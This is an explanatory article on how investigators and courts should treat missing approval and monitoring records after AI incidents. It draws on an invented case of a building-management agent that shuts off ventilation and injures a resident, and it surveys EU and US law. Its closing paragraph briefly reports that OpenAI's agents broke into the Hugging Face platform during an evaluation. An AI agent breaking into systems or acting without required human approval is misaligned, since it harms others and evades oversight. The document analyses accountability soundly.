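# What a missing safety record should imply in an AI incident investigation

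## What a missing safety record is

A missing safety record is a document or log entry that investigators expect to find after an accident and do not find. When the accident involves an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the records that matter most are approvals, test reports and monitoring logs. These oversight records show that a person or a monitoring system checked, approved, tested or stopped the AI system. A gap is the absence of an oversight record that an investigator had reason to expect. Doctors, judges, auditors and statisticians disagree about what a gap proves. Some treat an unrecorded step as one that was not taken. Others hold that a gap proves nothing by itself, and still others treat it as one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest.

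The definition includes "had reason to expect" because nobody can fault a company for lacking a record that no rule, contract or habit led anyone to look for. The expectation must have a source, such as a statute, the company's own rules, or the way its software normally behaves.

### The ventilation case

Suppose a property company buys an AI agent from a software firm to run the equipment in an apartment building. An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions with little human help. One night the agent shuts off the ventilation, the air in one apartment turns bad, and a resident is injured. The property company's rules require a named employee to approve every such shut-off, but no approval is on file.

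The case is invented, and simple on purpose. Even so, any of these histories could lie behind the gap:

- Nobody approved the shut-off. The agent never asked, or it asked and got no answer.
- The employee approved it by telephone and nobody wrote that down.
- Someone recorded the approval, and the company lost the entry when it moved to new software.
- The system recorded the approval and later deleted it on schedule, along with everything else of that age.
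- Someone destroyed the record on purpose after the injury.
- The record exists, and whoever has it is holding it back.
- The logging system was down that night.
- Nobody ever built a system to record approvals. The rule was in the staff handbook and the software had no place to enter one.

Only some of these histories show whether the employee approved. If the logger broke or was never built, the employee may or may not have approved. Destroyed or withheld records are also less conclusive than they seem, because the missing entry could have been a refusal.

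A step is "unrecorded" if nobody ever wrote it down, whether or not anybody took it. It is "unknown" if the investigator's evidence cannot settle whether anybody took it. The telephone approval is unrecorded, but it becomes known if the phone company's records and a witness confirm it. An approval stored on a server that the investigator cannot reach is recorded but unknown to that investigator. Backups, access logs and interviews can sometimes show which history is true.

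With AI systems, records probably go missing for innocent reasons more often. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that much of the evidence closest to an incident exists only briefly and that systems rarely save it. One example is the context window, the full text available to the model when it acted. If the agent's request for approval existed only there, it may have been lost within minutes without anyone deleting it.

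The other difficulty is that a different organization may hold the record. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an incident at a financial firm whose purchased AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can read its own logs and prompts, but only the model's provider can inspect the model. An outside regulator starts with little more than the system's inputs and outputs and needs the provider's cooperation to learn more, but there is no standard procedure for such disclosure. Similarly, in the ventilation case, the property company may honestly lack a record that the software firm holds, so an investigator who is told that nothing is on file should ask whose files were checked.

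### Four conclusions that people run together

People easily turn "There is no approval on file" into "they let the machine do it and a man got hurt". The second statement contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One factual claim is that the employee skipped the step that night. The list of histories shows how many other explanations the missing record could have.

A missing record has little bearing on the separate claim that the employee did the step badly, for instance by approving the shut-off without checking which flats the fans served. A careless approval can still leave a complete record, since a careless click looks much like a careful one in the log. The privacy professionals' association IAPP sets a higher bar for proof of human oversight under EU law: a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a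 record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A log line with the word "approved" would meet few of these requirements.

A gap in the records bears most directly on the claim that the company breached a duty to keep them, but only if that duty existed. The company's rule requires an approval, but it does not obviously require anyone to write the approval down. A company that deletes logs on a lawful schedule also breaches no duty, as long as it had no notice of a claim or an investigation.

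The missing record gives the least support to the last claim, that the omission caused the injury, because that claim depends on what would have happened if the employee had been asked. If she would have approved the shut-off anyway, say because the fans go off for cleaning every month, asking her would not have spared the resident. Occasionally the missing entry itself does harm. For example, a night porter who read "ventilation off" in the log might have switched it back on. But that argument concerns the missing record rather than a missing approval, and it holds even if the employee did approve.

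### Inferences, presumptions and the burdens of proof

In a lawsuit, "the burden of proof" covers two separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to present some evidence on a point, and a party that presents none loses the point before the court weighs the evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, so doubt counts against the party who bears it. If the resident sues, they start with both burdens in an ordinary civil case. When the evidence about the approval is evenly balanced, the resident loses that point, even though nobody has shown that the employee approved anything.

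An inference is a conclusion that a judge or jury may, but need not, draw from the evidence. If the employee normally recorded every approval and her phone shows no calls that night, a judge might well infer from the empty file that she never gave approval. An adverse inference is the conclusion that the missing evidence would have hurt the party who should have produced it. Courts often draw it after spoliation, which means destroying, altering or failing to preserve evidence that a party had a duty to keep.

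A rebuttable presumption, a legal rule that treats a fact as true until the other side disproves it, leaves the court less freedom. If the law presumed that an unrecorded approval never happened, the company could not rely only on the resident's lack of proof. In US federal civil trials, a presumption normally shifts only the burden of production, so the company would need to offer some real evidence of approval, and the resident would still have to convince the court. Other presumptions shift the burden of persuasion as well. Lawmakers tend to use presumptions where one side holds most of the evidence, as the EU has done against defendants in product liability cases who fail to disclose it.

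All these rules exist because a court has to decide between the resident and the company. It cannot return a finding of "unknown", so if the evidence is inconclusive, the party with the burden of persuasion loses.

An auditor is under no such pressure. An audit compares what an organisation does with a standard, here the rule about approvals, and "we could not verify that this control operated" is an acceptable result. It does not mean that the control failed. A safety investigator tries to find out why the accident happened and how to prevent the next one. In aviation, safety investigators do not apportion blame. An investigator can leave the question of approval open and still recommend that the agent be unable to stop the fans until an approval is in the system. The same gap in the record might therefore lead a court to rule against the resident, an auditor to report an unverified control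 and an investigator to recommend new software, without these conclusions contradicting each other.

### Which AI records the law requires

The most detailed statute is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its record-keeping rules cover systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples, including safety components in critical infrastructure, robot-assisted surgery, CV-sorting software and credit scoring. The Act splits the duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. In the ventilation case, the software firm is the provider and the property company is the deployer.

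The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically over their whole lifetime. These are events that help people spot risks and monitor how the system operates. The article does not mention human approvals, except that remote biometric identification systems must log the people who verify the results.

How long a record must be kept depends on its type. RGPD's *Article 18 Documentation keeping*, a website's copy of the Act, lists documents that a provider must keep for ten years after the system goes on the market, including the technical documentation, the quality-management documents and the declaration that the system conforms to EU law. Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to RGPD's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*.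 The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. An approval click would normally be recorded in the logs. An investigator who arrives more than six months after an incident could therefore find complete design documents but no record of what anyone did at the time, because the logs had been lawfully deleted.

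The European Commission's *Article 73* covers incident reports. A provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that cannot reach the provider must report the incident itself. The provider must also investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes until it has told the authorities.

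Almost none of this binds anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" of July 2026, postponed the start of Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I.

The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the omnibus did not postpone it and the general rule in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets that date. But the duty covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the omnibus did postpone the rules that define those systems. The duty therefore probably applies to nobody before December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is consistent with this reading,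 since it does not include incident reports among the rules whose enforcement starts in August 2026.

Under the omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start never has to comply unless its design changes significantly. If one unit is sold before then, later units of the same type and model are exempt on the same terms. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission must also specify, by 2 August 2027, where product-safety laws already give equal protection, and it may then limit certain duties, including those in Articles 12, 18 and 19. One change strengthens record-keeping by letting the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, order a company to retain data and documents. This power applies only to systems the Office supervises, chiefly those whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model.

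The ventilation agent probably would not count as high-risk. The omnibus excludes systems that serve only automation, convenience or performance optimisation from the definition of a safety component, unless their failure would endanger health. An agent that can cut off people's air is therefore probably still a safety component. But a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to critical infrastructure or to a product that needs third-party assessment under EU product law, and the fans of an apartment block don't fit either category well. If the agent counted as part of a machine, the AI Act's logging rules would apply to it only through separate Commission acts, due to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions that those acts must reflect do not include Article 26, which requires deployers to keep logs. So for now, and perhaps for years, the reason to expect an approval on file is the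 company's own rule.

American state law applies instead to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act requires developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk-management documents and report safety incidents. The heaviest duties fall on large developers; Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, puts the revenue threshold at $500 million. The agreed text keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and omits the outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

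Those 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Without a dated record of that determination, the state would struggle to tell whether a report came late.

*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains that the March amendments brought RAISE into line with California's earlier SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Neither statute covers a property company that runs a building with a model someone else developed.

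Everyone else in the United States has only advice to follow. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the federal agency for telecommunications policy, recommends keeping records for as long as a system is in development or use and for some years after that. One organisation that commented suggested three years, and another suggested at least seven. In many places, an injured resident has two or three years to sue. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short by comparison, and routine deletion probably explains many gaps.

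## The view from medical law that an unrecorded step was not taken

Nurses and doctors learn the saying "if it wasn't documented, it wasn't done" early in their training. It is not literally true, because a nurse can turn a patient and forget to record it. But the saying is much easier to defend as a rule for deciding lawsuits, and the German Civil Code contains a version of it.

The legal rule is narrower than the saying that an unrecorded step was not taken. It covers only steps that someone had a duty to record, and the record-keeper may still prove that the step was taken. The injured person also still has a good deal to prove.

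### The German presumption

*Beweisrechtliche Bedeutung der Behandlungsdokumentation* (Cramer, 2025) quotes two provisions that work together. One of them, section 630f, requires anyone who treats a patient to keep a file, on paper or electronically, and to write it up close in time to the treatment. The file must contain every measure and result that is essential, from a professional point of view, for present and future treatment. The statute's examples include diagnoses, examinations, findings, interventions and consents. The practitioner must keep the file for ten years after the treatment ends, as the retired appeal judge Jaeger notes.

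Under section 630h(3), if a practitioner did not record an essential measure that was medically required, or did not keep the file, the law presumes that the practitioner did not take that measure. Losing the file therefore has the same effect as never writing the entry. In the ventilation case, a rule like this would require the company to prove that its employee approved, whether the approval was given by telephone and nobody noted it, or was recorded and then lost in a software move.

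This presumption shifts the burden of persuasion to the practitioner. The provision has applied since February 2013, but the courts had developed the rule long before. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH, applies the same presumption, reasoning that the patient should get some help in proving a case that the doctor's breach has made harder to prove.

In *Beweiserleichterung zu Gunsten des Patienten im Arzthaftungsprozess* (2019), Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), clarified how much a missing record helps a patient who sues. A surgeon had treated a man's injured foot with a protective boot, then replaced it with a plaster cast on 25 May 2010. The man developed a chronic pain syndrome and blamed the cast, saying the surgeon had not cut it open to leave room for swelling. The surgeon said he had, but his file for that day mentioned neither the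 cut nor the condition of the foot.

The appeal court in Karlsruhe drew two conclusions from this. Since the surgeon had not recorded the condition of the foot, the court concluded that it was as the patient described it, swollen and painful all over. A foot in that state needs a cast with a cut in it, and since the file mentioned no cut, the court concluded that the surgeon had not made one. The BGH accepted the presumption that an unrecorded step did not happen, but objected to the conclusion about the swelling. A court may assume that an unrecorded finding would have favoured the patient only if such a finding was sufficiently probable, and the appeal court had not considered whether it was.

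The difference matters for AI incidents because an investigator may be missing sensor readings as well as approval records. Under the BGH's reasoning, a missing approval record could support the conclusion that nobody approved the shut-off, but a missing air-quality reading could not by itself support the conclusion that the air was already bad.

The BGH also held that the presumption does not directly reverse the burden of proof on causation, so the patient must normally still prove that the omitted step would have made a difference. However, German courts do presume causation after a gross error, and a presumed omission may count as one. The court found no rule that lets a judge disregard the rest of the file because of a gap on a decisive point, although the lower court in Karlsruhe had apparently assumed there was one.

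Within those limits, the presumption is hard to rebut. In 2014 the BGH decided the case of a heart patient who stopped breathing in intensive care and later died; DGUV (2015), the association of German accident insurers, reprinted the judgment. The family said that a nurse had left him alone for 18 minutes, while the hospital said it was about three. A blood test taken around the resuscitation showed a very high level of carbon dioxide, which could have come from ten to fifteen minutes without breathing or from a dose of sodium bicarbonate during the resuscitation. The file contained no record of bicarbonate. The appeal court nevertheless thought a dose quite possible, because the chief surgeon had testified that giving it was routine, the court's expert suspected that many teams never note it, and the file had other gaps.

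The BGH rejected all of that. If the drug belonged in the file, the court had to presume that nobody gave it, which ruled out the innocent explanation for the blood test. The presumption applies even if practitioners often neglect to record such steps, and even if the whole file is patchy. The court refused to let a common breach of duty excuse the people who commit it. An investigator who only wanted to know what happened would take the forgetting into account, since a missing note is weak evidence about whether this team gave a drug if half of all teams forget to note it.

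### When an entry earns trust

The BGH's *Geburtsschaden* judgment of 5 December 2023 (VI ZR 108/21) holds that an existing entry does not settle the matter in the doctor's favour, even though a missing entry counts against the doctor.

A midwife was looking after a woman in labour and monitoring the baby's heart. The trace was abnormal from 15:00 and severely abnormal from 15:55, and she did not react. Her notes record that she showed the trace to a junior doctor at 19:10. She telephoned him at 19:36, he came by 19:45, and doctors delivered the baby by emergency caesarean at 20:20. The baby had irreversible brain damage. The child's health and care insurers sued. The midwife's liability was soon settled, and the dispute turned to the doctors. If the junior doctor had seen the trace at 19:10 and done nothing, he would have made a gross error.

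Nobody could confirm the entry. Neither he nor the parents remembered him being there at 19:10. He argued that he always initials a trace he looks at, and that his initials were missing. But they were also missing for 19:45, when he certainly did look at it.

The appeal court in Koblenz found the evidence unclear but decided against the doctors, because it held that the notes were correct unless the doctors proved otherwise. The BGH overturned this and sent the case back. A signed private document proves that its author made the statement in it, but the judge decides on all the evidence whether the statement is true. A proper paper record, written promptly and free of signs of alteration, falsification or contradiction, can persuade a judge that the recorded step took place. The other side need only show that the accuracy of the content remains doubtful, not prove the opposite, according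 to the summary by the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2024).

The midwife's entry carried even less weight. It incriminated a colleague, and she might have written it to reduce her own liability. The BGH called such an entry ambivalent because it was as consistent with her inventing the episode to shift the blame as with her showing him the trace. Section 630h(3) did not help the insurers either. It came into force after the birth, and in any case it attaches consequences only to missing entries and lost files, so it creates no presumption that a recorded step took place.

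Suppose that in the ventilation case the software firm produces a log in which the agent asks for approval and the employee grants it. The property company is then roughly in the junior doctor's position, because the record comes from a party that would like to shift the blame. The comparison is imperfect, because if the software writes its log automatically, before anyone knows about the injury, the entry is not written to shift blame for it. The log's reliability then depends more on whether the firm could have edited it afterwards.

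The BGH had ruled on editable records two years earlier, on 27 April 2021 (VI ZR 84/19). A patient had gone blind in one eye and sued the ophthalmologist. Schwiegk, in *Dokumentationssoftware veraltet*, reports that the main dispute was whether the doctor had dilated the patient's pupils at the first examination. Her electronic file had an entry for it, but her software allowed later changes without marking them. The court held that an entry in such a file is no evidence that the doctor took the step. According to the insurer HDI (2023), part of the reasoning was that electronic files, unlike paper ones, carry a risk of accidental deletion.

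On the BGH's 2023 account of section 630h(3), the presumption applies only when the entry or the file is missing, so an editable entry does not trigger it. Such an entry no longer helps the doctor, but the patient has to prove the omission by other means. This creates an odd incentive, because a doctor can be better off with an unreliable record than with an honest blank. The fix is not difficult, since many practice systems can be made to meet the court's standard, according to *Rechtssichere digitale Dokumentation*, an article for doctors alarmed by the ruling.

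### What the 2026 bill would change

A bill that the Green group introduced in the Bundestag on 7 July 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Patientenrechtegesetzes* (Heitmann, Gumnior and colleagues, 2026), would keep the presumption that an unrecorded step was not taken and add a second presumption about what the record does contain. A court would take the recorded content as correct, for the patient's benefit, unless the practitioner proves the opposite. This is close to the Koblenz rule that the BGH rejected. The sponsors object that patients must currently provide full proof of a doctor's error even when the doctor's own file describes it.

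Under the new rule, a patient could hold the doctor to what is in the file, while the doctor could still use it only as ordinary evidence. It is less certain whether the rule would have changed the result in the midwife's case. The draft requires a practitioner who has recorded a measure to disprove it, but does not specify whether one practitioner's entry binds another whom it incriminates.

Several other proposed changes concern the reliability of the file. At present a correction must leave the original content visible and show when someone made the change. Heitmann and colleagues would also require it to show who made the change and why. Patients could demand the change logs of electronic files, and the practitioner would have to confirm in writing that the copy is complete. If a practice wrongly refused access or handed over an incomplete file, the limitation period would not start until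 the patient had seen the complete file.

The bill would also lower the standard of proof for causation, the point on which many patients lose their cases. A court could find that the error caused the harm if this was more likely than not, whereas German courts must now be fully convinced. For a patient who benefits from the presumption about a gap in the records but fails to prove causation, this change might matter more than any of the bill's provisions on records.

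### Valcin and the missing operative note

The leading American case is the Supreme Court of Florida's *Public Health Trust of Dade Cty. v. Valcin* (1987). Gregoria Valcin had a sterilisation operation at Jackson Memorial Hospital. A year and a half later, an ectopic pregnancy ruptured and nearly killed her. She claimed, among other things, that the surgeon had operated negligently, but her only medical witness could not say that the surgeon had departed from accepted standards. An operative note normally describes almost every cut, but the parties disputed whether an adequate note existed for her operation.

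The lower appeal court made the consequence of the missing record depend on why it was missing. The hospital first had to prove, by the greater weight of the evidence, that nobody had deliberately omitted or removed the record. If it did, the court would presume that the surgeon had operated negligently, and the hospital could rebut that presumption by the same standard of proof. If the omission was deliberate, the presumption became conclusive, so the hospital could not rebut it and Valcin would win on liability.

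The Supreme Court struck down the conclusive presumption for two reasons. It violated due process, because the hospital could not show that the operation had been competent. It was also unnecessary, because trial judges already had a range of sanctions for a party that deliberately interferes with records, and a jury could infer from such interference that the missing pages contained signs of negligence.

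The court kept the rebuttable presumption, but the plaintiff must first show that the missing record hinders her ability to establish a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to win if the other side offers none. A missing operative note will usually not matter if the complaint is that the doctor missed a diagnosis or never explained the risks. Negligence in keeping records, the court wrote, "does not necessarily bear at all" on whether the surgeon operated negligently.

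The court then had to choose between two kinds of presumption in Florida's evidence code. The first shifts only the burden of production. It disappears once the other side offers credible evidence, and the jury never hears of it. The second shifts the burden of proof and stays in force until the other side persuades the jury that the presumed fact is false.

A vanishing presumption would have been nearly worthless to Valcin. It would disappear once the surgeon and his staff testified, from what the court called selective recollection, that everything had gone well. She would then have no note and no expert opinion to set against their account, and the judge would probably direct a verdict for the hospital.

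When most vanishing presumptions disappear, the plaintiff can still rely on the underlying facts to support a logical inference. A posted letter probably arrived, for example, even if the law no longer presumes that it did. The Supreme Court of Florida said a missing note is different. The absence of surgical records may look suspicious to a jury, but it "alone would seem insufficient" to support a logical inference that the surgeon was negligent. This is the most important passage in the case for anyone who wants to borrow the rule. The court adopted a strong presumption because the evidence was weak, and justified it by fairness between the parties and a public policy that surgeons should keep adequate notes. It quoted an earlier description of such presumptions as "expressions of social policy".

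The opinion is inconsistent about which burden shifts. In several places, including the closing instructions to the trial court, it refers to the burden of producing evidence. But of the two kinds of presumption, the court chose the one that shifts the burden of proof, and its argument against the vanishing kind would be pointless if only the burden of production shifted. The better reading is that once the plaintiff has shown that the gap hinders her case, the burden of persuasion on negligence passes to the defendant.

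Florida and Germany start from much the same point but arrive at different rules. German law presumes that the doctor did not take a particular step, and the patient must still show that this was an error and that it caused harm. Florida law presumes negligence itself, which helps the plaintiff far more, but she must first show that she needs the presumption. In the ventilation case, the German rule would presume that the employee did not approve, and the Florida rule would presume that the company was negligent. But the German rule might not apply, because it requires a duty to record and the company's handbook may not contain one.

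### Where the presumption stops

In *Anesthesiology Care Consultants v. Kretzer* (2001), a Florida District Court of Appeal case, a mother claimed that the anaesthesia for her daughter's sinus surgery had injured the girl's jaw joint. She sued the anaesthetists' firm and the outpatient centre where the surgery took place, which had monitored the girl's recovery. The trial judge applied the Valcin presumption to both. The centre settled for $250,000 after one day of trial. The jury then put 80 percent of the liability on the centre and 20 percent on the anaesthetists.

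The appeal court reversed the judgment against the anaesthetists. The only evidence of poor record-keeping concerned the notes made after the operation, which were the centre's responsibility, and the gap in them did not hinder the case against the anaesthetists. The mother had also offered no expert evidence that the anaesthetists had done anything wrong. She asked for a new trial to prove her case without the presumption, but the court refused because she had known for two years that the defendants disputed it. A plaintiff who relies only on a gap in the records can therefore lose the case if the court rejects the presumption.

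A hospital has a duty to maintain records, but only the surgeon can write the operative note, and many surgeons are independent contractors. The court in Valcin also said that a hospital generally should not pay for what such a surgeon failed to write. The hospital in that case was responsible for the omission because the surgeon was its employee. Where an AI provider and a deployer share the record-keeping, a court would likewise have to decide which of them was responsible for a missing record before using it against either.

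The mother in *Kretzer* also argued that the operative notes were suspicious because they reported nothing adverse. The nurse anaesthetist had no memory of the operation but said she would have noted any problem. On her account, a blank in the chart meant that nothing had happened. This inference is sometimes reasonable, because people record complications when something unusual happens, and nobody writes "no jaw injury" after sinus surgery. The clinical saying that an unrecorded step was not taken applies to steps that staff must record every time, not to events they record only when they occur, such as the alarms in an alarm log.

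Evidence law recognises testimony about what a person always does. Rule 406 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence admits habit and an organisation's routine practice as proof that the person or organisation acted the same way on a particular occasion. In *Belknap v. Meakes* (1989), the British Columbia Court of Appeal accepted that a doctor's evidence of an invariable practice may be convincing. Most doctors sued years later can offer nothing better, because routine examinations are too alike to remember individually.

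Courts give testimony about usual practice less weight when the witness had a duty to record the step. Bogoroch's *Sutherland Estate v. London Health Sciences Centre* (2025), an account by a Canadian law firm that acts for injured patients, describes a recent example from Ontario. An elderly woman came to hospital confused by a urinary infection, and four days later she fell. Hospital policy required a fall-risk assessment form for every patient, but nobody filled one in before the fall. The form would have led to a plan for helping her to the toilet, which she needed to use about every fifteen minutes. A nurse testified that under her usual practice the patient would have had help.

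The judge gave that very little weight. The nurses had "deprived the plaintiffs and this Court of useful information", and she found that failing to assess the risk and document a toileting plan fell below the standard of care. The estate still lost because the defence had evidence that the bleeding in the woman's brain was there before the fall, so the estate could not show that better care would have changed the outcome.

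The judge weighed the nurses' testimony, found it poor because the form was missing, and accepted other evidence. She did not presume that an unrecorded step was not taken. The decision therefore seems more modest than Bogoroch's reading of it, as part of a trend toward the saying "If you didn't write it down, it didn't happen". Bogoroch is a firm that represents patients, so it has reason to hope for such a trend. In the 2023 German case, the junior doctor's claim about his initials failed because the trace showed an occasion on which he had broken his own habit. An investigator can similarly test an employee's claim that she records every approval by checking whether she did so on other nights.

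Employment law, by contrast, has a related rule that can treat unrecorded work as done, because the employer had the duty to record it. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), workers claimed unpaid wages, and the employer had not kept accurate records of their hours. The US Supreme Court held that the workers had to prove they had done some work without proper pay, and then needed only enough evidence to support a reasonable estimate of how much. If the employer could neither provide precise figures nor show that the estimate was unreasonable, the court could award approximate damages. The two areas of law agree only that the party with the duty to keep a record should bear the consequences of a gap in it, and that principle does not make an unrecorded step less likely to have happened.

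### Why the record-keeper should bear the doubt

People who defend the presumption mostly begin with the surgeon's control of the evidence. An unconscious patient cannot know what the surgeon did, while the surgeon knows and writes the only account. The Supreme Court of Florida relied on the doctor's exclusive knowledge and the patient's relative ignorance, and Heitmann and colleagues want the side that controls and documents the treatment to bear the risk. The LSU Law Center's *Medical Records as a Plaintiff's Weapon* observes that American courts and juries usually give a defendant the benefit of the doubt, but not when the defendant's own incompetent record-keeping created the doubt. The same argument applies easily to a resident who was asleep while an AI agent switched off the fans.

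Recording a step also takes little effort compared with reconstructing events years later. In the Ontario case, a nurse could have completed the form in a few minutes, and without it both sides had to go through a trial. The argument is stronger for software, where writing a log entry takes almost no time or computation, although somebody has to build the feature first. It is weaker for a person who approves something by telephone in the middle of the night.

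The remaining reason is that the record is part of the treatment. The next shift has to know what the last one gave the patient, so a doctor who does a test and tells nobody has done only part of the job. Section 630f reflects this by requiring a record of what is essential for present and future treatment. For the same reason, German law imposes no duty to record information for medical purposes if nobody would need it for further care, and its absence from the record then has no special consequence. For an AI system, the matching question would be whether a later operator needs to know that someone approved an action, as a night porter who finds the ventilation off plainly does.

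One objection to this presumption is that staff often don't record good care when it is most urgent. A team trying to restart a heart should not stop to fill in a chart. A rule that treats unrecorded steps as not taken therefore most disadvantages people who were busy doing the right thing, and it may reward a colleague who stepped back to write. Studies that compare charts with what staff did could show how often this happens.

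German law partly addresses this problem by requiring a record close in time to the treatment, which leaves room to write the notes once the patient is stable. A lawyer for the doctors' association Virchowbund, quoted in DocCheck's *Vorsicht vor nachträglicher Änderung der Patientenakte*, confirms that doctors may add to the file later if the additions are recognisable as such. But late notes carry less weight as evidence. In the midwife's case, the doctors wrote their reports the day after the birth, and the Koblenz court discounted them because the doctors already knew how badly things had gone. A late note can still be used against its author. In the intensive-care case, two of the nurses wrote an incident report from memory two days afterwards, and the times in it suggested an absence much longer than three minutes. In its 2014 judgment, the BGH told the lower court to pay particular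 attention to that report.

That case was itself about a resuscitation, and the BGH made no exception for emergencies. But it only assumed, for the purposes of the appeal, that the team had to record the bicarbonate, so a court could still find that some steps do not have to be recorded in an emergency. Urgency can therefore affect whether the hospital had to record a step, but if it did, the hospital cannot avoid the presumption by pointing out how hectic the night was.

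Some records can be made automatically. Germany's emergency call centres currently have no statutory duty to document the medical instructions they give on the 112 line, even when they talk a caller through a resuscitation. Heitmann and colleagues propose such a duty, with records kept for ten years, and would expressly allow audio and video in patient files. Recording a call takes none of the dispatcher's attention. An AI agent can likewise log its own requests without taking up staff attention, so a company that could have had such a log will find it hard to argue that its staff were too busy to keep records.

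## Presumptions about missing evidence in AI liability law

The idea that a missing record should count against whoever was supposed to keep it entered the European debate about AI in 2019. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent panel set up by the European Commission, proposed a duty to build logging into products and a presumption against a party that could not produce the logs. EU lawmakers have since adopted a rule against companies that withhold their logs, but they have been more cautious about logs that do not exist.

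### What the expert group proposed

Key finding 20 would require producers to "equip technology with means of recording information about the operation of the ...", which the group called "logging by design". The duty would apply only if the information was "typically essential for establishing whether a risk of the technology materialised" and if logging was proportionate, given its cost, the danger and the effect on other people's rights. The group thought that a self-driving car should keep logs, because crashes are common and serious and the extra equipment adds little to the price, but that a talking AI doll should not, because its logs would contain a child's conversations.

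Under key finding 22, the penalty for "the absence of logged information or failure to give the victim reasonable access" to it should be "a rebuttable presumption that the condition of liability to be proven" with that information "is fulfilled". The group illustrated this with two self-driving cars that collide where they would normally have exchanged signals about which goes first. B is injured and sues A, who refuses to disclose her car's log. The court should then presume that A's car signalled B's car to go first but went first itself.

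In a variation, A's car never logged the data. A still has to pay even though she did not design the car, but she has a claim against the producer under key finding 23. The group was thus willing to hold missing data against someone who had not caused the gap, whereas the Florida appeal court in *Kretzer* refused to do so with the anaesthetists. Under the group's approach, the property company in the ventilation case might have to compensate the resident and then recover the money from the software firm.

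It is less clear whether the presumption requires a breach of the logging duty. Key finding 22 mentions only the absence of the information, while the group's explanation refers to a failure to comply with a duty to log and disclose. In discussing causation, the group also considered evidence missing for reasons other than concealment. It described defendants who produce no evidence "either strategically or because the evidence was lost or never generated", and noted that focusing on the party in control of the evidence is one way to help a claimant. The group argued that digital technology makes detailed records possible and that the victim should not suffer when they are missing. It gave no figures on how often a missing log hides a fault.

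### The AI Liability Directive and the dispute over reviving it

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the directive would have worked alongside each member state's rules on liability for fault. It could therefore have helped someone suing either a careless user of AI, such as the property company, or the maker.

Under Article 3 of the proposal, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose or preserve evidence about it if the claimant plausibly blamed the system for the damage. A claimant could request an order even before suing, if the provider or user had already refused a direct request for the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed an order about evidence at its disposal, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the duty of care at issue.

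Article 4 let the court presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output or failure to produce one. The claimant had to prove the fault, unless the court had presumed it under Article 3, and prove that the output or failure caused the damage. It also had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output or failure. For systems outside the high-risk category, the court would presume this causal link only if the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could rebut the presumptions of both fault and causation. Article 5 required the Commission to review the rules later and consider strict liability (liability without fault) and compulsory insurance.

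Article 3 was narrower than the expert group's proposal because its presumption of fault applied only when a defendant disobeyed a court order. A missing log alone did not trigger it. Article 3 would also have done little for the injured resident, since the ventilation agent probably does not count as high-risk.

The proposal had opponents from the start. Parliament's internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). A Liberal member said that many stakeholders knew of no case that existing law failed to cover (Agence Europe, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and it did so that October. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, called this a "strategic mistake" that would leave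 AI liability to 27 national legal systems (ITPro, *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*). In December 2025 Parliament's legal affairs committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

The argument resumed in a plenary debate on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules and the centre-right opposed them. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants an act that also covers testing and development. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and an agent under test is arguably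 not yet a product on the market.

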